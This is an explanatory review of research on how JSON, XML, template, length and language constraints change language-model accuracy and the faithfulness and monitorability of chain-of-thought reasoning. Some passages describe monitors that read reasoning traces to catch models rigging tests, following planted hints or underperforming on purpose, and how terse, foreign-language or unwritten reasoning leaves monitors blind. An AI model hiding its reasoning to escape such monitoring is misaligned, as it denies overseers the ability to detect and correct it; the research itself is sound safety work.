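# How output format and style constraints affect language model reasoning and its faithfulness

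## What do format and style constraints act on, and how is faithfulness measured?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and people who build software on one usually need that text to meet certain requirements. A format constraint is a requirement on the form of the text, such as JSON, XML or a template. A billing program, for example, may need JSON, a notation that puts named fields between braces so that other programs can parse them. A style constraint governs the language, length or wording of the model's reasoning. A call centre may want everything in Spanish, and whoever pays for the computing time will want it short. Both kinds of constraint can change the answer as well as its presentation, because a language model does part of its reasoning by writing.

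### Writing as working memory

The model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce the next token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each pass uses the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the result of a long calculation.

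In the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the top layers' results can return to the bottom layers only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which then serves as working memory. Step-by-step text written before a final answer is usually called chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues add that because models learn from human language, they mostly use the written steps as people would, and people can read them.

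The argument depends on the architecture. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times per token, which adds depth without adding written text. They found no evidence that these models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of matching size or depth, though extra loops made monitoring harder on some tasks under stress tests.

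Korbak and colleagues also distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to. When a constraint stops the model from writing its reasoning, accuracy drops on the first kind of task, which is easy to detect with a test set. On the second kind, the answers may stay just as good, but there is no record of how the model reached them.

When a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, its chain of thought appears in the same output as the answer, and training has pushed all of that output towards looking helpful and harmless. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace in a separate channel before giving a visible answer to the user or the receiving software. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, and where they reward only the final answer, the trace affects the reward only through its effect on that answer. The trace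 can therefore contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Outsiders cannot always read the trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left the Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Claude 4 series out of a comparison because their developers released only summaries of the traces.

### One problem in five forms

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, illustrate their methods with a short algebra problem. In an invented population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of the population has at least four? The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. A model could give it in any of these ways:

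| Requirement | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| None | Out of 100 people, 30 own a television. 24% of 30 is 7.2, so the answer is 7.2%. |
| JSON with a reasoning field | `{"reasoning": "30 owners per 100 people; 0.24 × 30 = 7.2", "answer": "7.2%"}` |
| JSON with only an answer field | `{"answer": "7.2%"}` |
| Terse style | 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, 7.2% |
| Filler tokens before the answer | . . . . . . . . . . . . 7.2% |

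When the unconstrained model reaches its final answer, it has already written out the multiplication and only has to copy the result. JSON with a reasoning field keeps this advantage if the reasoning field comes first. If the answer field comes first, the reasoning is written too late to help produce the answer. With only an answer field, the model writes just a brace and a field name before the result, so it has to do the multiplication internally. The terse version keeps the arithmetic but drops the explanation of why the two numbers are multiplied. Filler tokens, here dots, give the network extra passes before it must answer, but no written intermediate result to read back. Current models would probably answer 7.2% in all five formats, and a problem with ten dependent steps would be a harder test.

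Developers can also impose the same requirement in different ways. A prompt can ask for JSON, but the model may still get it wrong. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar at each step, even if the model would otherwise have chosen it. Language forcing includes imposing a language through an instruction, through the decoder, or by writing the first words of the reasoning for the model to continue.

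Length pressure may be an instruction to be brief, a token budget or a reward during training. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three training methods. The first cuts every response off at a fixed limit, so it puts no pressure on responses that were already short. The second states a target length in the prompt and penalises responses that are longer or shorter. The third rewards correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the pressure to shorten never stops.

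The effect of a format requirement also depends on which part of the output it covers. Under answer-only JSON, a reasoning model can do the television multiplication in its trace and return only 7.2%. A model without a trace has nowhere to write the multiplication, so a finding about JSON on one kind of model may not apply to the other. Models follow instructions about the trace itself less reliably. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that frontier reasoning models had little control over what their traces look like.

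### Faithfulness and monitorability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. If a model saw the television question in training, recalls 7.2%, and writes out a correct multiplication anyway, its answer is right but its reasoning is unfaithful, because the multiplication played no part in producing the answer. A wrong answer can also come from the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in a model's reasoning to 20% and let the model continue. It reached 6%, which was not among the multiple-choice options, and picked 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

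Monitorability is how well an outside reader of a model's reasoning can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it rigged a software test or gave in to a user's opinion. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, to cover actions, outputs and other available evidence as well as reasoning.

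Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues note that a monitor that can't read French gets no information from a model that reasons faithfully in French. Reasoning can also be monitorable without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in long multiplication. Its text omits part of the computation, but any monitor that can fill in the product can follow it. A tight length limit is more likely to cause gaps in the text, while a forced language or private shorthand could leave all the information there but make it unreadable to the monitor.

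The same OpenAI researchers consider faithfulness too strict a standard for oversight, and hard or impossible to measure. Their point about measurement is fair, because nobody can directly observe what determined an answer and every available test relies on indirect evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different faithfulness measures gave diverging results on the same data. A claim that some format made reasoning less faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

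### Planting a hint

Testers can measure faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option D, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to D and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning left out something that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier evaluation that used six types of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

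Scoring is complicated because a model would sometimes give the hinted answer even without the hint. Guan and colleagues work through a case with four options, where the hint points to D. Without the hint, a guessing model picks D 25% of the time. With it, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so D appears in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85 of the samples. The measurable effect is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, so at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the D answers must be due to the hint. The true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%, but a tester who sees only the answers cannot know that. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full marks for detection once it flags 71% of the D answers.

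Small samples also cause measurement errors. In one OpenAI training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test for deliberate underperformance. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to questions where the planted information had no real effect, but chance differences made it appear to have one. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether to include a question and the rest to score it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Tests of this sort look for a weakness that disappears as models improve. A capable model ignores the professor, which leaves nothing to measure.

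### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues intervened on the text of the chain of thought. They cut it off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer immediately. If the answer already matched the one given with the full text, the remaining sentences had come after the decision. In other runs they inserted a mistake, as in the television problem, replaced all of the reasoning with dots, or reworded it to see whether particular phrasings carried hidden information.

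With a 175-billion-parameter model, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra set and less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. How much the answers depended on the chain of thought had little relation to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic task, it added only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, it lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in several tasks where it helped.

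In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) test how individual steps in a response affect the model's final answer. They have the model finish the response 50 times from each step and measure the share of completions that reach its original answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences about a possible error looked almost the same, but only one changed this share. It uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. Language models did poorly at identifying the influential steps from the text, especially in responses that ended in a correct answer.

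However, a logically indispensable step can still score low on this test. As Du and colleagues point out, such a step does not change the count if the model would have written it, or something equivalent, on nearly every attempt. The multiplication in the television problem is probably an example.

### Predicting answers to related questions

If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on this expectation, and Mayne and colleagues turned the idea into a measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG). A predictor, itself a language model, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a related question, say about a heart patient who differs only in age. It guesses the tested model's answer to the related question, once without the written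 reasoning and once with it. Where a_no and a_cot are the shares of correct guesses without and with the reasoning,

NSG = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no).

If the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, it has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.33. NSG is 1 if the reasoning makes every answer predictable, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it misleads the predictor. Mayne and colleagues measured values of 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models, mostly using the explanations in the visible answer; reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. Some explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men, on the principle that it should not actively intervene, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

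NSG is limited by how consistently a model answers. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B otherwise, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time, however faithful the reasoning is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated the resulting ceiling on NSG for three small reasoning models before any length training. The models scored between 30% and 38%, with ceilings of 64% to 73%. A constraint that makes answers more erratic will lower NSG even if the text loses none of its information, so studies should report the ceiling alongside the score.

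### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues measure monitorability with g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the monitored property and passes 95% of the cases without it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores 0 because the true negative rate is then 0. Unlike plain accuracy, g-mean² does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

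In hint tests, the true positive rate is the share of D answers a monitor flags divided by the minimum share worked out above (0.71), so a monitor that flags 60% of them gets 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85. Across their tests, monitors that read only the trace did considerably better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers, so a constraint that empties the trace would remove the more useful source.

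### What can happen to the computation

Constraining a model that was reasoning freely can have three effects on the computation behind its answer. The computation can be lost, so the model gets more answers wrong because it relied on text it can no longer write. It can stay visible in the trace, in a reasoning field, or in terser wording that a reader can still follow. Or it can continue inside the model's layers, where it affects the answer but leaves nothing readable in the text. One constraint may produce a mix of these effects, even within a single response.

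Accuracy can reveal lost computation, but it cannot distinguish computation written in the trace from computation done silently in the model's layers. The output `{"answer": "7.2%"}` is correct in either case. Reading the trace only partly settles the question, because the answer may not depend on a multiplication written there. Testing this requires removing or altering the multiplication and seeing whether the answer changes, or checking what a reader can predict from the trace.

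Unwritten reasoning can do harm when a model follows a user's hint or decides to rig a test, though not when it multiplies two numbers. Models can also do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in base models to better reasoning without a chain of thought. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

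## Does requiring JSON, XML or a template make models reason worse?

A format tax is a model's accuracy with free-form output minus its accuracy when the output must follow a required format. Since 2024, researchers have reported format taxes of more than 60 percentage points, of about zero, and below zero. Much of the disagreement arises because their comparisons differed in prompt wording, template size, problem difficulty and how much room the model had to finish its answer.

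### The first reports of a loss

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The three reasoning tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names. In Shuffled Objects, several people swap items in pairs and the model works out who ends up with what. The templates had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Each score was an average over nine wordings of the prompt.

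On GSM8K, asking for JSON lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 49.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 74.7% to 48.9% for Llama 3 8B, and from 86.5% to 23.4% for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%, and it gained almost 12 points on Last Letter. XML and YAML (another notation for named fields) also hurt some models but not others.

Models did even worse on Last Letter in JSON mode, in which the provider's software makes them produce valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored below 2%, and Llama 3 8B scored below 8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it answered before it reasoned. When Tam and colleagues let models answer in ordinary language and then convert the result to the required format (decoupling), most scored about the same as with no required format.

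On classification tasks, however, requiring JSON sometimes improved accuracy. On DDXPlus, where the model picks one of 49 diseases for a patient, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% with requested JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the set of possible answers reduces selection errors. But Llama 3 8B fell from 65.3% to 39.5% on a stereotype classification task.

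Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses on GSM8K could not be parsed by software because of errors, which probably explains most of its large drop in score. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, the same model scored 87.0%. But parsing errors can't explain Llama 3 8B's drop on Last Letter from 70.1% to 28.0%, because only 0.15% of those responses failed to parse.

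### The rebuttals

Will Kurt works at .txt, a company that builds structured generation tools and so has a commercial interest in the question. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected mainly to the prompts. One of the JSON-mode prompts for Last Letter told the model that it must use "the tool", but didn't describe a tool, name any fields or mention JSON.

Kurt also objected to the original study's use of a second language model to extract the answer from each free-text response. He applied three extraction methods to one set of the study's recorded Llama responses. Measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a few looser patterns he wrote by hand.

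Kurt then re-ran Llama 3 8B with clearer prompts. Structured output scored 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects. However, both Last Letter prompts asked for JSON, and only the enforcement differed. That comparison shows that constrained decoding did no harm when the prompt already asked for JSON, but not whether asking for JSON does harm. The enforced version also allowed only four-letter answers, which by itself rules out some mistakes.

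Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, rewrote the unstructured prompts to stop asking for JSON. Llama 3 8B still did about as well with structure as without it. GPT-4o-mini also did about the same either way on GSM8K and Last Letter. On Shuffled Objects, however, it scored 95.1% in free text and between 79.7% and 89.8% in JSON, depending on how he obtained the JSON. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap, with 92.7% in free text and at most 69.5% in JSON.

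The prompt can matter more than anything else in these comparisons. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also tested Llama 3 8B on Last Letter with enforced JSON and the reasoning field first, but its prompt had no worked example, and the model scored 2.0%. The model had scored 77% with Kurt's prompt, which included one.

### A causal analysis that found little

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, considered differences in average accuracy too crude a measure. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, again with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. They tested the output format and the instruction as possible causes of changes in the answers. They varied the instruction by changing the role the model was asked to play. For maths problems,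 the standard role was a maths teacher, and the alternatives were a chef, a detective, a judge and an artist.

To test the format, the researchers held the role fixed and compared answers to the same questions with and without a format such as JSON. They used McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the format makes no difference, each remaining question is equally likely to favor either version. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one by chance alone. The researchers combined the p-values from the five roles, then held the format fixed and compared the roles in a similar way. They used the results to classify each task and format by whether the format mattered, the instruction mattered, both did or neither did. Where both did, they also checked whether format and instruction were statistically linked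 among correct answers and among incorrect ones.

They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are really 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two thresholds for the p-value, 0.05 and 0.1. Format had a detectable effect in three combinations:

- JSON lowered Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.
- YAML lowered a task about whether code compiles from 83.1% to 79.1%, though only at the looser threshold.
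- YAML raised Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.

Even if format never mattered, 24 tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce about one false alarm on average. GPT-4o produced two.

Failing to detect an effect is stronger evidence that JSON has little effect on some tasks than on others. JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33% on 40 questions about running mobile networks. A company would care about a change of that size, but 40 questions are too few to distinguish it from chance (p = 0.18). The evidence is much stronger for two tasks about judging credit assessments, which had 1,782 items each. JSON changed accuracy on those tasks by about one percentage point.

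Format affected some other models more than GPT-4o. The accuracy of its successor, GPT-4.1, fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on Shuffled Objects under JSON, while o3, a reasoning model, lost nothing. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3%, even though Yuan and colleagues counted only questions where its output was valid. Across the four smaller models they tested, requiring a format lowered accuracy in ten of twelve combinations.

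### A prose prompt with the same content

A prompt that requires JSON often also requires more content than the free-form prompt it is compared with. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controlled for this. The free-form prompt was one line telling the model to think step by step. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, numbered steps with a check on each, verification by an alternative method and a final answer. Another prompt required the same content in ordinary prose under headings. Comparing the JSON and prose prompts separates the effect of the format from that of the extra content.

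Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH (only the hardest level of its competition problems), a logical deduction task, Shuffled Objects, and MMLU-Pro (graduate-level multiple-choice questions). Fan used 300 problems from MMLU-Pro and 100 from each of the others. The mathematics results, in per cent correct, were as follows.

| Model | GSM8K, free | GSM8K, JSON | Hard MATH, free | Hard MATH, detailed prose | Hard MATH, JSON |
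|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.0 | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On the easy problems, JSON changed no score by more than 4 points. On the hard ones, Haiku lost 36 points and GPT-4o-mini 28, while Sonnet was unaffected. The extra content accounts for 8 points of Haiku's loss and 9 of GPT-4o-mini's. Fan attributes the remaining 28 and 19 points to the format. XML caused similar losses.

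Truncation caused most of the 28-point drop in Haiku's score that had been attributed to the format. Fan had capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit the cap. Of those 49 responses, 45 were wrong. When Fan raised the cap to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, which is 4.7 points below its score with free-form reasoning and slightly above its earlier score with the prose prompt. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that the format itself lowers scores. None of its responses hit the cap, and quadrupling the cap raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

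GPT-4o-mini also had most of the losses outside mathematics, dropping 24 points on Shuffled Objects, 19 on MMLU-Pro and 8 on logical deduction. Haiku's average on those benchmarks barely changed, but it gained 15 points on law questions and lost 13 on physics. Fan suggests that the JSON fields gave Haiku a useful structure for comparing legal options, whereas physics needs a continuous derivation.

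### The size of the template

Fan repeated the hard MATH test with templates of different sizes. The short one had fields for reasoning and an answer, the medium one had an approach and a list of steps, and the long one was the full 1,774-character prompt. Fan ran these tests at a different time from the main ones, so the free-form scores differ slightly.

| Model | Free | Short JSON | Medium JSON | Long JSON |
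|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With the short template, no model lost more than a point, even on problems that two of them failed about 40% of the time. This is probably the paper's most useful result for developers who only need a machine-readable answer. But GPT-4o dropped to 17.0% when the template had only an answer field, because it then had nowhere to reason.

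Delaying the format also helped. Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary language first and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it had to reason inside the long template and 89.0% in free form, recovering about 80% of the loss. GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. GPT-4o scored higher than in free form, 58.3% against 53.0%, perhaps because the two-phase instruction itself helped. But the delayed version also used much shorter JSON than the long template, and a short template had barely lowered scores even without a delay, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay and how much from the shorter format.

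The evidence that format doesn't hurt Sonnet is also weaker than the tables suggest. When Fan later re-ran Sonnet with the long template, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's serving system. That is possible, but Sonnet's free-form, short-template and medium-template scores stayed stable, so the change would have had to affect only long JSON. If the later scores are representative, the long template lowers Sonnet's score by about 30 points too.

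### Spare capacity as an explanation

Fan explains the results by spare capacity, the ability a model has left after meeting the demands of the task. To write valid JSON, a model has to keep track of brackets, field order and quotation marks while it works on the problem. It can do both if the problem is easy for it. A model near its limit starts to skip steps or make arithmetic errors. If the problem is far too hard for the model, its accuracy is already so low that the format can't reduce it much.

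How hard a task is for the model could explain why some studies find almost no effect and others find a large one. Yuan and colleagues found almost no effect on GPT-4o on GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects, where it already scored 94% or more. GPT-4o lost 12 points on Fan's hard MATH problems, where it solved only 56% in free form. Fan also estimated each model's capacity on a benchmark from its accuracy on the other hard benchmarks. Across 16 pairs of model and benchmark, lower capacity went with larger losses (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.047).

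However, Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same on hard MATH without a format, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of spare capacity. Fan instead points to how concisely they reason. On the 77 problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. This explains why Haiku ran out of space, but it is weaker evidence that JSON competes with reasoning when there is plenty of space.

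Template size could also explain why the studies' results differ. Yuan and colleagues used a two-field template, and GPT-4o lost no accuracy on hard MATH problems with Fan's two-field template either, so Yuan's null result might also have held on harder problems. Testing the capacity account would require varying difficulty and template size separately, but Fan's templates varied in length, number of fields and nesting all at once.

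The Shuffled Objects results don't fit this account well. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell 13 points from 98.5%, and in Castillo's zero-example test GPT-4o-mini's fell between 5 and 15 points from 95.1%. Both models started with high accuracy and used a two-field template, so they should have had capacity to spare. The task may be unusually sensitive because omitting a single swap makes the answer wrong, but these experiments did not test that. Developers whose applications track changes step by step should not assume that high accuracy in free text will carry over to JSON.

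### How much a small sample can show

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. It scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON. If format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. If one of those three had instead been solved only in free form, the figure would have been about 2%, and many readers would have called the result significant.

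On 198 doctoral-level science questions, Opus scored 4.0 points lower in JSON than in free form (p = 0.17). Pooling these with the AIME problems gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to pool them only after seeing the results. On 500 mathematics problems from a much harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Opus solved 28.8% in free form, and JSON made no difference. The capacity account predicts this pattern of a small loss near the model's limit and none far beyond it, but the evidence for the small loss is only suggestive so far. Turning on Opus's extended thinking, which lets it reason before writing the JSON, reduced the AIME gap to 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero on 133 problems.

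The null results on easy problems have the same weakness. Suppose that on 10 of 100 problems, only one of free text and JSON gives the right answer. An 8–2 split gives p = 0.11, so it would take a 9–1 split, a difference of 8 points, to get below 0.05. Fan's GSM8K results therefore make a very large loss of accuracy unlikely but don't rule out one of 3 or 4 points. Some of the gains in the rebuttals were equally small. Kurt's 4-point improvement on Last Letter came from six of 150 puzzles, and Yuan and colleagues later found wrong labels on five puzzles in that test set. Losses of 20 or 30 points are far too large to be this kind of noise, so the arguments about them concern prompts and truncation.

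### Tests from the second half of 2026

More recent tests mostly find small effects in capable models. Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with free reasoning followed by a JSON answer, enforcing the format in both cases. They tested Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026, with the separate thinking mode off. On GSM8K, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 91.9% when it reasoned inside JSON and 93.9% when it reasoned freely. On a harder version of Last Letter with eight names, the smallest model scored 20.4% inside JSON and 38.4% outside it. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, scored 81.1% and 83.9%. An earlier paper, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026), found substantial losses in open-weight models and little or none in most recent closed ones.

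*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON without enforcing it changed the accuracy of three open models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen scored only 27.2% in an early run because its thinking was truncated, and the same problem inflated Haiku's loss.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), an explicit JSON requirement raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on 1,080 decisions about preferences and constraints from 95.5% to 98.3%. Nearly all of the change came from matching problems, where correct decisions rose from 231 to 264 out of 270. Scores on the other three kinds of problem changed by at most one decision each.

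Larger templates need not reduce accuracy if they leave room to reason. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that writes logical derivations into a detailed JSON structure, with a free-text reasoning field at the start of each part. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The system also checks the structure of each response and prompts the model again if it is faulty, which was necessary for only 34 of 4,085 responses.

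The early finding that structure helps classification has some recent support. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested language models that grade other models' use of software tools. Asking one grader for a separate JSON entry on each criterion brought its verdicts 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the reference grades than a free-form prompt did. With a different grader, the advantage was 3.9 points on easy cases and 2.4 on medium ones, but free-form grading was 0.8 points better on hard cases.

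## Why does a required format lower accuracy, and what restores it?

Enforcing JSON involves both requesting it in the prompt and having the decoder block every token that would break the format. Researchers disagree about which lowers accuracy more. If the request causes most of the loss, a better decoder can't help much.

### How blocking tokens changes an answer

Constrained decoding repeats the same steps for every token. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The decoder sets the probability of all the others to zero (masking). It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalising), and picks a token as usual. If h is the prompt plus the text so far, and p(a | h) is the model's own probability for token a, the new probability is

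q(a | h) = p(a | h) / α(h) if the grammar allows a, and 0 if it does not,

where α(h) is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α(h) the feasible mass. When it is close to 1, the model was going to write something valid anyway, and masking changes almost nothing. When it is close to 0, the decoder pushes the model onto a path it would almost never have taken.

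Suppose a model gets the television question (24% of 30%) and the grammar allows only a number. The probabilities here are invented. Without the grammar, the model would start with "Out", the first word of a worked solution, 90% of the time, with "24" 6% of the time, with "7" (for 7.2) 3% of the time, and with something else 1% of the time. The allowed tokens, "24" and "7", have a total probability of 0.09, so renormalising gives "24" a probability of 0.06/0.09, or 67%, and "7" gets 33%. If worked solutions are right 98% of the time, the unconstrained model reaches 7.2% in 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.03, or about 91%, of its attempts. Under the grammar it does so in 33%. The decoder kept the model's two-to-one preference for "24" over "7", but that preference applied only to the rare attempts without working.

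Reddy and colleagues had a model solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in JSON with only an answer field, and it answered 27. That is the value of 2x − 1, so the model stopped before solving for x, which is 14. It gave 27 a probability of 0.46 and spread the rest over numbers such as 6, 28 and 84. With a worked draft in its context, it gave 14 a probability of almost 1.

Masking can also favour the wrong answer among valid ones, because the decoder checks only whether the next token is allowed, not how likely the model is to complete a valid answer after it. For example, a hospital form might accept only "acute bronchitis" and "viral pneumonia", while the model starts with "acute" 60% of the time and "viral" 40%. After "acute" it would write "sinusitis" 90% of the time and "bronchitis" 10%, and after "viral" it would write "pneumonia" 90% of the time. The model's probability for "viral pneumonia" (0.40 ×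 0.90 = 0.36) is therefore six times its probability for "acute bronchitis" (0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06). But both first words are valid, so the decoder picks "acute" 60% of the time and then has to complete it with "bronchitis". It produces "viral pneumonia" only 40% of the time, whereas sampling valid answers in proportion to their whole-answer probabilities would produce it 86% of the time. Doing this exactly is impractical for real grammars, so researchers have developed approximations, known as grammar-aligned decoding.

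Masking does not always lower accuracy, however. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the reasoning is already written and the grammar allows that answer. The constrained probability of a whole answer is its original probability divided by the feasible mass at each step, and dividing by numbers no larger than 1 can't make it smaller. In the hospital example, pneumonia rises from 36% to 40%, although bronchitis rises much more. The proof doesn't cover the television example because the grammar there removes the reasoning. When the grammar applies to the reasoning too, accuracy could rise or fall, according to their analysis.

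### Grammars that leave no room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves that a grammar that admits only short final answers limits a transformer to a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input, and one simple program must be able to generate the circuit for every length. Such circuits can multiply two long numbers, because much of that work can happen in parallel. They probably can't solve some problems that involve following a long chain of steps, such as deciding whether a driver can get from one point to another on a map of one-way streets.

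The proof relies on a transformer having a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce one pass through those layers, provided the model's numerical precision grows only slowly with the input. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model gets one pass. If it allows some finite list of answers, the number of passes can't exceed the length of the longest answer, however large the street map is. Stacking a fixed number of fixed-depth circuits gives another fixed-depth circuit, so the whole computation stays within TC⁰. The street-map problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, and most complexity theorists believe that NL is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer restricted to such a grammar can solve the problem for maps of every size.

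The limit disappears if the grammar requires reasoning before the answer. Each reasoning token can then record the internal state, the symbols being read and the movement at one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer's next pass uses the record so far to write the next step, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, some transformer can do this and still end with a valid answer, but they do not show that an ordinary trained model will.

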